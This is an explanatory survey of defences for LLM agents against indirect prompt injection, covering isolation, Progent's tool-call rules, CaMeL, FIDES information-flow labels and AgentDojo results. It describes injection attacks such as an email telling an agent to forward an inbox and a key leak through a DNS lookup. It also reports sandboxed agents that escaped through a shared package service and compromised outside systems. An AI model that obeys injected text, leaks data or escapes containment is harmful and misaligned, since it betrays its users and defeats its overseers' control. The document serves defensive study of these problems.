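# Isolation and information-flow control for securing LLM agents against prompt injection

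## How agents are hijacked, and why some defences sit outside the model

An LLM agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as functions that search a mailbox, open a web page, edit a file or pay a bill. The model chooses the steps as it goes. People use agents to write software, browse the web and deal with correspondence. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers. If one of them hides instructions in an email or a web page, the agent may carry them out with its user's permissions. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this indirect prompt injection in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. The incidents they list include intrusions into private GitHub repositories and attacks on users' bank accounts through web agents.

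Engineers train models to disregard injected instructions and add detectors to catch them. They also build defences outside the model, using ideas from operating-system security. Here they assume the model can be fooled, and use ordinary code to limit what it can do if it is. Access control restricts which apps, tools and arguments an agent may use. Information-flow control restricts where data may go and what it may influence. Whether these outside controls are worth using depends on how the agent works and how well current models resist injection on their own.

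### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most agents share. The application keeps a conversation history that starts with the developer's general guidance (the system message) and the user's request. It sends the model this history and a description of each tool and its parameters. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The model cannot run the function itself, so the application executes the call, adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The part of the agent that decides which tool to call next is the planner. In a simple agent, the planner is just the model, given the full history.

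Suppose a user asks an agent to post a summary of their recent emails to their Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model first outputs a call to a tool that reads emails, and the application adds the emails to the history. In one of them, an attacker, Eve, tells the agent to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. The history now contains both her instruction and the user's request. If the model then outputs a call to the email-sending tool with Eve's address in it, that call has the same form as a legitimate one, comes from the same model, and runs with the same permissions.

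The model may follow an attacker's instructions because the application flattens the message history into a single string before the model processes it. The history records who produced each message, but the markers between messages are part of that string, and a model follows them only as far as its training has taught it to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several American universities and other companies, contrasts this with protections in processors and databases. Processors can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but never both, so data from outside cannot run as code. Databases accept prepared statements, in which a user's input fills a slot and cannot turn into a command. A language model has no such partition, and persistent attackers have kept getting past the delimiters that developers train models to follow.

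Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not solve the problem, because agents sometimes need to follow instructions in the data they fetch. For example, an agent using an unfamiliar programming interface must follow its documentation. A rule that nothing in a web page or file may guide the agent would prevent much of what people want agents to do.

### What the attacker controls

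Most work on outside defences shares a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can and cannot do. In Costa and colleagues' version, the user's messages, the model, the system message and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and the tools' code is usually taken to be trustworthy too. The attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources, and can observe the effects of certain tool calls, for instance by receiving an email. Trusting the model here means assuming only that nobody has tampered with it; it may still follow the attacker's instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* drops even this limited trust and calls for security that holds whether a forbidden action stems from an attacker, a mistake or a model's own misaligned aims. IsolateGPT, a system that runs each app in its own compartment, also treats third-party apps as untrusted.

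Kim and colleagues class an attacker like Eve, who has no access to the agent or its user's prompts, as an external adversary. This is the weakest position an attacker can hold, but also a very realistic one because it requires so little. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 uses almost the same inbox example and points out that the attacker need not choose a victim, since one email can go to a thousand inboxes.

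### The case for defending inside the model

Training and detectors have two advantages over external rules. They block few legitimate tasks, because a well-trained model can still read every email and choose freely among its tools, and no rule bars a useful step because it resembles a harmful one. They can also stop attacks that change only the text the agent writes. If Eve had asked for a summary that omits her competitor's offer, the agent would have posted a misleading message to the right Slack channel with the right tool. Code that checks tool calls would not detect this, but a model that recognises the instruction as Eve's can ignore it.

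The newest models are also good at resisting injection. For the September card, the security firm Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, using attacks from public competitions that had worked across many models. Anthropic reports that, without any safeguard aimed specifically at injection, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% within fifteen. Within fifteen attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the best model from another laboratory and between 24% and 53% for most. In OpenAI's own August tests, which used different material, indirect attacks on its GPT-5.6 models succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

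Detectors lower the figures again. Anthropic runs probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and pairs them in its "auto mode" with a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls. In 110 browser scenarios this combination brought successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64% of attempts to none. (A successor model is already out: Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates from 9 November.)

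These rates depend, however, on the fixed set of attacks used in the test. The Decoder reported that 2.0% of Gray Swan's attackers succeeded against an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, within fifteen attempts. In the September card, the figure for Opus 5 is 4.8%. Between the two reports, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and had begun testing with its safety filters on. These filters hand some requests to an older model.

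An attacker who adapts to the defence does far better. Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker that refines its injections by trial and error. Its strongest version practised on the same 40 coding scenarios used to score it, with 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1 as users would encounter it, 56.87% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With the probes on, the success rate fell to 12.80%, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 scenarios. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, which is fair because a real attacker can seldom practise on the target.

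The safety filters had diverted about 64% of the requests to an older model, and every successful attack came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack, which is the best available evidence for the view that models are close to solving the problem. But a model can resist one set of attacks completely and still fail against the next. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 had let through no attacks in 129 browser scenarios, yet it was among the models that this attacker broke directly.

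### The case for enforcement by ordinary code

If 0.1% of injection attempts succeed, an attacker who sends an email of average quality to 100,000 inboxes, where each agent reads it once, should hijack about a hundred agents. The attacker can also improve the email and send it again. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. A bank or a hospital would want a guarantee that holds whatever the agent has read, such as "this agent cannot send mail to an outside address".

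Deterministic enforcement aims to make such statements possible by placing ordinary code between the model's request and its execution. The code always treats the same request the same way, whatever text the model has processed. If the rule allows email only to addresses that the user typed, the call that names eve@evil.com fails however Eve words her message.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes, for example, an agent that compiles bibliographies for an owner who wants every entry to come from one trusted database. The agent acts by writing small programs in the language Haskell. Only the function that queries the database can produce a value of the type "trusted entry", and the function that writes to the bibliography file accepts no other type. A program that would add an invented entry fails the type check, so it never runs.

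The ideas behind such checks are decades old, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* restates them for agents. Least privilege means a component gets only the permissions its task requires. Isolation keeps a component in a sandbox so that its failure doesn't spread. Android, for example, stops one app from reading another's files. Complete mediation means every request must go through the check.

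The last is easy to get wrong. In a recent incident, OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes for internal training and evaluation, with some model-level safeguards disabled and direct network connections restricted. The agents could still reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make internet requests on their behalf. They used it to get out and compromise systems at the AI company Hugging Face. No outside attacker was involved. The position paper treats the episode as a failure to mediate every path rather than as proof that containment is hopeless, though it grants that such a boundary is difficult to build around large general-purpose services.

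Permissions alone don't prevent leaks, because a permitted action can carry data that should stay private. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for human approval before running many network commands, but not before running one harmless-looking command that tests whether a server is reachable. Researchers showed that an injection in a code file could make the agent put secret keys in the server name it looked up, and the lookup sent them to the attacker.

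Information-flow control attaches labels to data that record who may read it and whether it is trusted, and these labels travel with the data. Dorothy Denning gave the idea its standard mathematical form in 1976, in which labels are ordered by how restrictive they are, and anything computed from several sources gets a label at least as restrictive as each of theirs. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. Likewise, a text with even one untrusted source counts as untrusted.

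An administrator can also read such rules, and can tighten them without reopening a hole that an earlier version had closed, whereas retraining a model offers no such assurance. But the rules guarantee only what someone wrote into them, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating a user's wishes into correct rules as an open research problem. The paper supports keeping model-level defences as a complement, but not as the only barrier.

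### The Dual LLM pattern

Applied naively, labels would prevent the email agent from doing its job. Once the planner's input includes Eve's email, its context is tainted, meaning that everything the model produces from it, including the next tool call, counts as untrusted. A rule against taking consequential actions (those with effects that matter outside the agent) from a tainted context would stop the agent from sending the inbox to Eve, but it would also stop it from sending the summary to Slack.

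In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed a way round this, the Dual LLM pattern, which splits the work between two models. The planner has the tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined LLM reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code passes material between them and shows the planner only the names of variables. For the running example, Costa and colleagues spell out the resulting plan in three calls:

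1. The planner calls the email tool, and the code stores the emails in a variable without showing them to the planner.
2. The planner asks the quarantined LLM to summarise that variable, and the code stores the summary in a second variable.
3. The planner calls the Slack tool with the name of the second variable, and the code inserts the text.

Eve's sentence reaches only a model that cannot send anything. The planner chose all three calls from the user's request, before any stranger's text could influence it. Eve can still spoil the summary, for example by making the quarantined LLM return an empty one, so attacks that change only text still work. The pattern is also harder to apply when the next step depends on what the emails contain. An agent that should create a calendar entry only if somebody has asked for a meeting must find out from the mailbox whether anyone has. Two information-flow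 systems, CaMeL and FIDES, start from Willison's division and try to loosen it safely.

### AgentDojo, the common yardstick

Researchers have tested nearly all the systems in this field on the benchmark from Debenedetti and colleagues' *AgentDojo* (2024). It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; a bank account; a travel-booking service; and a Slack team. Costa and colleagues count 97 user tasks, which are ordinary errands, and 36 injection tasks, which are attackers' goals such as sending out private data. Each test pairs a user task with an injection task from the same setting and places the malicious text where a stranger's words would normally appear, in a file or the body of an email. The 2024 paper counted 629 of these security tests. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026)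 reports over 900 combinations.

A run is summarised by its attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal, and its task completion rate, the share of users' tasks that the agent finishes. Ordinary code computes both by checking the simulated world after the run, for example to see whether an email was sent or money was transferred. This avoids relying on a model as judge, whose verdicts can be inconsistent. The code still makes mistakes sometimes. When Costa and colleagues checked by hand the attacks that had been counted as successful, they found some in which a policy had blocked the attacker's call.

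AgentDojo's age matters more. Its creators described their own attacks as relatively simple, so stopping all of them is little evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who had studied it. The tasks are also mostly short. Some require the agent to follow instructions in a file, chiefly in the banking setting, but a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, places much more emphasis on this. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on models that vet an agent's steps, describes AgentDyn's tasks as longer, with plans that change along the way and third-party instructions that help the user. A defence that gets its AgentDojo score by blocking every outside instruction would do worse on AgentDyn.

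## Limiting what apps and tool calls may do: IsolateGPT and Progent

The Dual LLM pattern keeps Eve's email away from the planner. Access control lets the planner read the email but uses ordinary code to check each attempt to cross a boundary. IsolateGPT puts that boundary between apps, so a hijacked app cannot access another. In Progent, the boundary is between the agent and its tools, and every tool call has to match a rule.

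### A compartment for each app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants such as ChatGPT that can run apps by outside developers. Each app consists of a plain-language description and, usually, the addresses of the developer's online services. The assistant loads these descriptions into a single model's context, together with data from the user's earlier conversations, so text from any app can change how the model uses all the others.

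IsolateGPT, posted in March 2024 and presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, replaces this shared space with a hub and spokes. Each app runs in its own spoke, a separate operating-system process with its own model and memory. The hub receives the user's request and uses a model to plan which apps are needed. The hub and every spoke each have a module called the operator that handles messages. Operators contain no language model, so an attacker cannot manipulate them through prompt injection.

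Suppose the user wants to email a report stored in a cloud drive. The email spoke cannot open the drive, so its operator requests the necessary function from the hub, which does not reveal which app will supply it. The hub returns the formats for a valid request and a valid answer. The email spoke's model fills in the request, and the hub passes it on if the user consents. The answer comes back by the same route, again with the user's consent. Operators drop any message that does not fit the format.

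Fixed formats give good protection when the answer is a date or a whole number, which leaves no room for an instruction. They give little protection when the answer is free text, so the design then depends on the user reading the message. The hub compares each request with the plan it made before any app ran, and adds a warning to the permission dialog if the plan did not include that step. Users can grant permissions once, for a session or permanently, but not permanently for irreversible actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

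To demonstrate isolation, Wu and colleagues wrote two ride-hailing apps, Metro Hail and Quick Ride. The malicious Quick Ride instructed the model to add $10 to whatever fare Metro Hail reported. They also built VanillaGPT, a system with the same features but no isolation. When a user asked VanillaGPT for the cheapest ride, its model followed the instruction and raised Metro Hail's fare. In IsolateGPT, the instruction reached only the model in Quick Ride's own spoke, which never handled Metro Hail's fare. A new spoke with no app then compared the two unaltered fares.

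The same isolation also prevents some accidental leaks. In another trial, the user had told a medical app about a recent heart operation, and later booked a flight through a travel app that asked for "personal" information. VanillaGPT shared the medical history with the travel app, while IsolateGPT first asked the user for permission.

Isolation does much less against Eve, who wants the email app to forward the inbox. That app already holds the inbox and can send mail, so nothing needs to pass between spokes. Wu and colleagues place injection inside a single app out of scope and aim only to stop it from spreading. The attack in their own trial used a malicious email to request documents from the cloud drive, so it had to cross from one app to another, where the user could stop it. Only the consent dialog before an irreversible action could stop Eve's simpler request.

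The hub has weak points too. *ACE* (2025), which proposes a competing architecture, shows that a malicious app's description can mislead IsolateGPT's planner, and that an app's output can disrupt or hijack the plan's execution. Wu and colleagues had assumed that somebody vets the descriptions before an app reaches the store. ACE instead uses only trusted components to plan, and checks the plan against security policies before running it.

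### What 1,598 attacks measured

For a larger test with GPT-4, Wu and colleagues took the attacks in InjecAgent, an existing injection benchmark, and added 544 that targeted data in the assistant's own memory. Without isolation, 20.2% of the 1,598 attacks succeeded. Many of the rest failed because GPT-4 recognised the instruction as malicious, especially when the harm was obvious. Attacks aimed at direct financial harm succeeded 9.8% of the time, while attempts to steal data from an app succeeded about a third of the time. The thefts had to hijack two apps in turn, and attacks that hijacked the first app also hijacked the second about four times out of five.

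With isolation, the attack led to a permission dialog in 7.6% of cases, and all of those dialogs included a warning. Because this figure counts dialogs rather than successful attacks, comparing it with the 20.2% does not show that attack success fell by more than half. The success rate with isolation could have ranged from zero, if users heeded every warning, to 7.6%, if they always clicked "allow". The test did not measure how users would respond, and the team's instructions for reproducing its case studies assume that people reject a request that comes with a warning.

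That assumption is more plausible if warnings are rare in normal use. A test made up entirely of attacks can't show whether they are.

### Rules for each tool call

A rule about recipients would have stopped Eve's email without asking anybody. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), posted in April 2025 and since revised, describes a system built around such rules. A Progent policy is a list of rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. For example, a rule might allow `send_slack_msg` when `to` equals `alice`. Conditions can also compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern.

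When the agent requests a call, the code first checks the forbid rules and blocks the call if one matches. Otherwise, it checks the allow rules and lets the call through if one matches. A call that matches no rule fails, so nobody has to foresee every harmful action. By default, the agent then receives an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, and it can carry on with something else.

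Developers can build this check into the agent, or users can put it in a proxy between an existing agent and its tools. The proxy is easier to install because it requires no changes to the agent's code. However, mediation is incomplete because calls to the agent's built-in tools don't pass through the proxy.

Some rules can stay the same for every task. An organisation can put these in a fixed policy that takes precedence over all other rules, so a call it forbids is always blocked. A bank could enforce its ban on outside email this way. Most permissions, however, depend on the task. An agent needs to send email when asked to "email Alice an update", but letting it do so is dangerous when the request is "summarise my unread emails". Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each task from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside content.

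Often the request doesn't contain enough information for this. In Shi and colleagues' version of the inbox example, the user asks the agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The first policy can only allow a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack, which requires tools that the first policy blocks. The policy has to change during the run, and the model that rewrites it has to read outside material, which a few steps later includes Eve's message.

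### How a solver checks changes to the rules

Progent lets this model propose any policy change, but ordinary code decides whether it needs approval. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing if *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning the old policy already allowed everything the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion, even one that removes nine permissions and adds one. Narrowings take effect immediately, while expansions need approval.

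The code cannot compare the two sets call by call, because a free-text argument has endless possible values. It translates the rules into logic instead. For a tool *t* with arguments *v*, let Φ(*P*, *t*, *v*) be true when no forbid rule in *P* matches the call and at least one allow rule does. The new policy is a narrowing if, for every tool and all possible arguments,

Φ(*P′*, *t*, *v*) ⇒ Φ(*P*, *t*, *v*).

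An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be satisfied, searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not.

1. The agent finds Alice's list. The model proposes rules that allow reading recent emails, looking up the user's Slack handle and sending Slack messages to anyone. The old policy allowed none of these calls, so this is an expansion and somebody must approve it.
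2. The lookup returns the handle `alice`, and the model proposes to allow Slack messages only to `alice`. The old rule accepted every recipient, so it already allowed all of these calls. The solver finds no counterexample, and the narrower rule takes effect automatically.
3. The agent reads the recent emails, including Eve's. Suppose her text fools the model into proposing a rule that allows `send_email`. The old policy had no rule for that tool and so blocked it entirely. A call to `send_email` with Eve's address is a counterexample, which makes the update an expansion.

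If the approver refuses, the policy stays as it was. The agent's attempt to forward the inbox fails, and the summary still goes to Slack.

Between two approvals, then, the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. The property needs almost no proof, since the code makes no other kind of change without approval.

This property answers an objection in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes an earlier version of Progent that guarded against bad updates by splitting the job into two prompts. In the first, the model judged whether a tool call might justify an update, without seeing the call's result. In the second, it saw the result and wrote the new policy. Villa and colleagues object that the second step still depends on the model ignoring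 instructions in untrusted text, so an injection might loosen the rules. The revised system keeps both prompts and adds the solver. An injection can still corrupt the proposed policy, but it can at most trigger a request for approval of new permissions.

The guarantee depends on the first policy. If the model wrote that policy too generously, the agent has too many permissions even when confinement works. The solver also compares only what two policies allow, without checking whether either matches what the user wants. For example, after the first step above, the agent may message anyone on Slack. If an attacker's text reached the model at that point, an update restricting messages to Eve's handle would also count as a narrowing and take effect without approval. An attacker could also get the policy narrowed until the agent can no longer finish its task.

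*NOMOS* (2026) avoids some of this by not using the model during the run. It compiles an organisation's written policy into rules and verifies them before the agent starts work.

### What the attack tests show

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB (Agent Security Bench), which has ten agent scenarios and five injection templates, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved an attacker's tool whose name and description closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues report that hand-written rules reduced the rate to zero, but according to *NOMOS*, the public code reproduces only the variant with model-written policies.

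In all these runs the system approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this as a worst case, a user who clicks "yes" to everything. It also means that the headline figures do not test monotonic confinement, because a proposal to add `send_email` would have gone straight through. They tried other settings on AgentDojo:

| How Progent handles policy changes | Attack success rate |
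|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| The first policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Every expansion refused automatically | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The first policy, which the model writes from the user's request alone, already blocks the great majority of AgentDojo's attacks. Refusing all expansions does better than keeping the policy fixed. Neither setting can add permissions, so the gain must come from narrowing the rules during the run. Approving all expansions is only slightly worse than refusing them all, so these attacks rarely got GPT-4o to write a harmful expansion that the agent then used, which is due more to the model than to the solver.

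Shi and colleagues obtained the zero in the last row by assuming a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any update that adds a malicious address. The result shows that good approvals are enough to stop these attacks, but ordinary users may not give them.

Progent also helped models that were harder to fool, though not as strong as the newest models. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model fine-tuned to resist injection.

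An attacker who knows how Progent works can target the model that writes the policy. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks, again approving every policy update. One hid an instruction telling the model to "allow all tools" if its job was to update policies, another reminded the model to permit whatever the injected task needed, and AgentVigil, an automated attack tool, generated the third. The attacks raised the success rate only slightly.

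Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, repeated the test independently, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both agent and policy writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then disguised the malicious action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, to try to get the policy writer to permit it. Attack success fell further, to 2.6%. They suspect that the polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. No attack succeeded in the office setting even without Progent, so only the banking and Slack results can show whether Progent reduced attacks.

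In November 2026, *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions such controls check, called this the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. That overlooks the tests by Progent's own team, but even counting those, the evidence is limited. None of these studies used a strong attack optimised using the model's internals, or an attack confined to calls that the policy already permits.

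A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate by blocking too much. On the longer and less predictable tasks of *AgentDyn* (2026), most of the defences running on GPT-4o let very few attacks through but also stopped a good deal of legitimate work. Narisetty and colleagues list Progent among the systems tested on AgentDyn.

### What a permitted call can still do

Shi and colleagues exclude two kinds of attack from Progent's scope. One changes only the text the agent writes, and the other stays within the permissions the task requires. For example, an agent asked to book a hotel must be able to book hotels, so an attacker can try to steer it towards one valid hotel rather than another. The team left out two AgentDojo attacks of the second kind, arguing that someone who controls the listings could mislead a human just as easily by editing them.

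That argument is reasonable for hotels, but it doesn't cover all misuse of permitted calls. Suppose Bob sends an email with a hidden instruction to include the company's salary list in any reply, and the user asks the agent to reply with a meeting time. The policy must allow email to Bob. If it also lets the agent read the folder that holds the list, the agent can send Bob the salaries using only permitted calls. A human reviewer might approve this policy, because reading files and writing to Bob are both sensible permissions for an office assistant.

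A tighter rule on the message body would rarely help, because the body is free text and nobody can list in advance what a good reply contains. The email is harmful because its contents came from a file Bob may not read, and Bob's own text caused the agent to include them. Progent's rules cover tool names and arguments. Narisetty and colleagues point out that it does not track where the data in those arguments came from, and that monitoring only the traffic to and from tools cannot reveal how a model turned untrusted text into an argument. Blocking this email while still allowing an honest reply requires information-flow labels.

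## Tracking what untrusted data may influence: CaMeL and FIDES

To block Bob's attack but allow an honest reply, a check needs information about whose text led the agent to make the tool call and who may read the data in it. The tool's name and arguments don't include this information. CaMeL and FIDES attach it to data and update it as the agent works. The two systems differ mainly in whether the planner may see what the agent has fetched.

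### CaMeL: a program written before the data arrives

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in March 2025. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, but the planner writes a whole program in restricted Python, based only on the user's request. An interpreter made of ordinary code then runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs to interpret text, it calls a quarantined LLM, which returns a structured value such as an email address.

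*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) gives an example in which a program reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined LLM find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob the text "Meeting at 3pm". The messages can't add a fourth step, because the planner finished the program before the interpreter fetched them. But an attacker can post a false address for Bob in the channel. If the quarantined LLM returns that address, the program runs as planned but emails the wrong person.

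CaMeL handles this by tagging every value with a capability, which records the value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that takes the arguments with their capabilities and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for direct messages could deny any message whose recipient came from an untrusted source. Another could block messages to Bob that contain anything derived from a file he may not read.

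This protection covers only the influence that the system tracks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) notes that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound, and describes two gaps. First, CaMeL raises a variable's label only in the branch that runs. If a secret causes the program to skip a change to a public variable, the variable still counts as public although its value now reveals the secret. Second, the code around the interpreter can retry a run after a policy blocks it. Whether a block occurred can depend on a secret, and nothing tracks the retries, so repeated runs could reveal the secret bit by bit.

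Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, also point out leaks through loop counts, error behaviour and running time. These leaks all require a program with a particular structure, and the attacker doesn't write CaMeL's program, so they probably weaken a security proof more than they help an attacker. Tallam and Miller's other, more practical objection is that CaMeL trusts the user's prompt, so a user tricked into pasting in an attacker's text gives that text control of the plan.

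Recent attack tests provide little evidence of how much protection the capabilities add. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack setting with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. All 105 attacks failed with every model, even with the policy checks switched off. These attacks probably no longer work on such models, since the team's own system also stopped all 105 without its policies. CaMeL still keeps its two models apart when the checks are off, which might also explain its result, but this is less likely.

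### Labels and policies in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft presented in May 2025, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planner chooses each call after the previous one has returned. It labels every message, tool result and argument with its integrity, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and its confidentiality, the set of people who may read the data.

When something draws on two sources, FIDES combines their labels by Denning's rule, an operation written ⊔:

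T ⊔ U = U

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

FIDES gives a language model's output the combined label of everything in the model's input, because ordinary code cannot track how the model mixes its inputs.

Two basic policies use these labels:

- **Trusted action:** a consequential call may run only if the planner chose it in a trusted context and its arguments are trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** a call may send data to a group of recipients *R* only if all of them are among the data's permitted readers *S*, that is, if *R* ⊆ *S*.

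Used alone, the permitted-flow policy still lets an injection trigger calls. It limits the damage, though, because data can reach only people who are already allowed to see it. The trusted-action policy alone lets private data leave only when no untrusted text has influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues argue that we can then assume the release was intentional.

Suppose only Bob and the user may read Bob's email, and only Carol and the user may read the salary list. Only the user may then read a reply that draws on both, so the agent cannot send it to Bob. A reply containing only a time that the user typed satisfies both policies, as long as the planner hasn't read Bob's text. But if the agent has to find a free slot in a private calendar, the permitted-flow policy blocks even a legitimate reply. Somebody must first decide to release the time to Bob, a step called declassification.

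### Hiding data from the planner, and letting it look

Because the trusted-action policy blocks every consequential call from a tainted context, FIDES tries to keep the planner's context trusted by hiding data in variables. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with that of the planner's context. If adding a field would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Other fields stay visible, so the planner might see when an email arrived but not its subject or body.

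The Slack summary then takes the same three calls as in the Dual LLM pattern, but with labels on the data. The emails and the quarantined LLM's summary of them both go into untrusted variables. If only the sender and the user may read each email, and the senders differ, then only the user may read the summary.

The strict trusted-action policy would block the last call, which sends the summary to the user's Slack, because the message is untrusted. FIDES can apply a finer rule that requires only the choice of call and the recipient to be trusted. Both came from the user's request, and only the user will read the message, so FIDES allows the call.

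The planner could still read Eve's instruction to forward the inbox, because FIDES gives it a tool for opening variables. If it opened the email and obeyed her, the forwarding call would come from a tainted context and send data to someone who is not a permitted reader, so either policy would stop it.

CaMeL and FIDES differ mainly in whether the planner can change its plan after seeing the data. CaMeL's program can branch on the data it reads, but only in ways the planner planned for before any data arrived. The FIDES planner can look at the data and change its plan, but it can then no longer take consequential actions. The designs also express rules differently. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that CaMeL's policies can state conditions that a comparison of labels cannot, but that its security then depends on each tool's policy being written correctly.

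FIDES also lets the planner learn limited information about hidden data. Suppose the agent should create a calendar entry only if somebody has asked for a meeting. The planner asks the quarantined LLM whether any email requests one, and the software that generates the model's output permits only "yes" or "no". If the planner reads "yes", the quarantined LLM extracts the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool.

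The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records its type. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no answer to a choice from a fixed list to free text. A policy can endorse the yes-or-no answer, meaning it treats the answer as trusted for this purpose, because a single bit cannot hold an instruction. Eve can still flip the bit and cause an unwanted calendar entry. The type also doesn't record how many answers the planner has read. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the label is the same after twenty questions, even though Eve may have chosen up to twenty bits that influenced the plan.

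### What explicit secrecy guarantees

Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two possible states of all the data that the tools can read or write. Write *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ if the two states agree on everything public and differ at most in their secrets. A run of the agent makes a particular sequence of tool calls, and *g* is the combined effect of that sequence on the data. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if

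*d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ ⇒ *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂).

Repeating the same calls with different secrets would result in the same public data, so none of the calls copies a secret into a public place.

The definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, so it doesn't cover secrets revealed by the choice of calls. Suppose an agent posts "done" in a public channel only if a certain name is on a confidential list of redundancies. The word "done" contains no secret, but anyone in the channel who knows the rule learns whether the name is on the list. A stronger property, noninterference, would prevent this leak. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because after any call that might read a secret, the agent could no longer use a tool with publicly visible effects. Their model also leaves out timing and the size of network packets, and it treats the language model as deterministic.

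The policies also don't make the agent's output true or its decisions sensible. Eve can still get a false statement into the summary. In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines, which it treated as untrusted, and GPT-4o never opened them. GPT-4o decided from the visible amounts and dates that a large payment was suspicious, and changed the password. The policies allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

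### From 152 successful injections to none

For the attack test, Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o and an AgentDojo attack in which the attacker knows the agent's tools and specifies which ones to call. They inspected the injections that the benchmark had scored as successful and removed those they considered incorrectly scored.

| Agent | Successes scored by AgentDojo | Successes after manual check |
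|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 160 | 152 |
| Tool Filter, no policy checks | 25 | 20 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 23 | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 3 | 0 |

Without policy checks, the FIDES planner can open untrusted variables and act on them, which is how 21 injections succeeded. That is no better than Tool Filter, a simple defence in which the model picks the tools it needs before starting and loses access to the rest. Policy checks stopped all injections against both FIDES and the basic agent, but FIDES can finish more of the users' tasks with those checks in place than the basic agent can.

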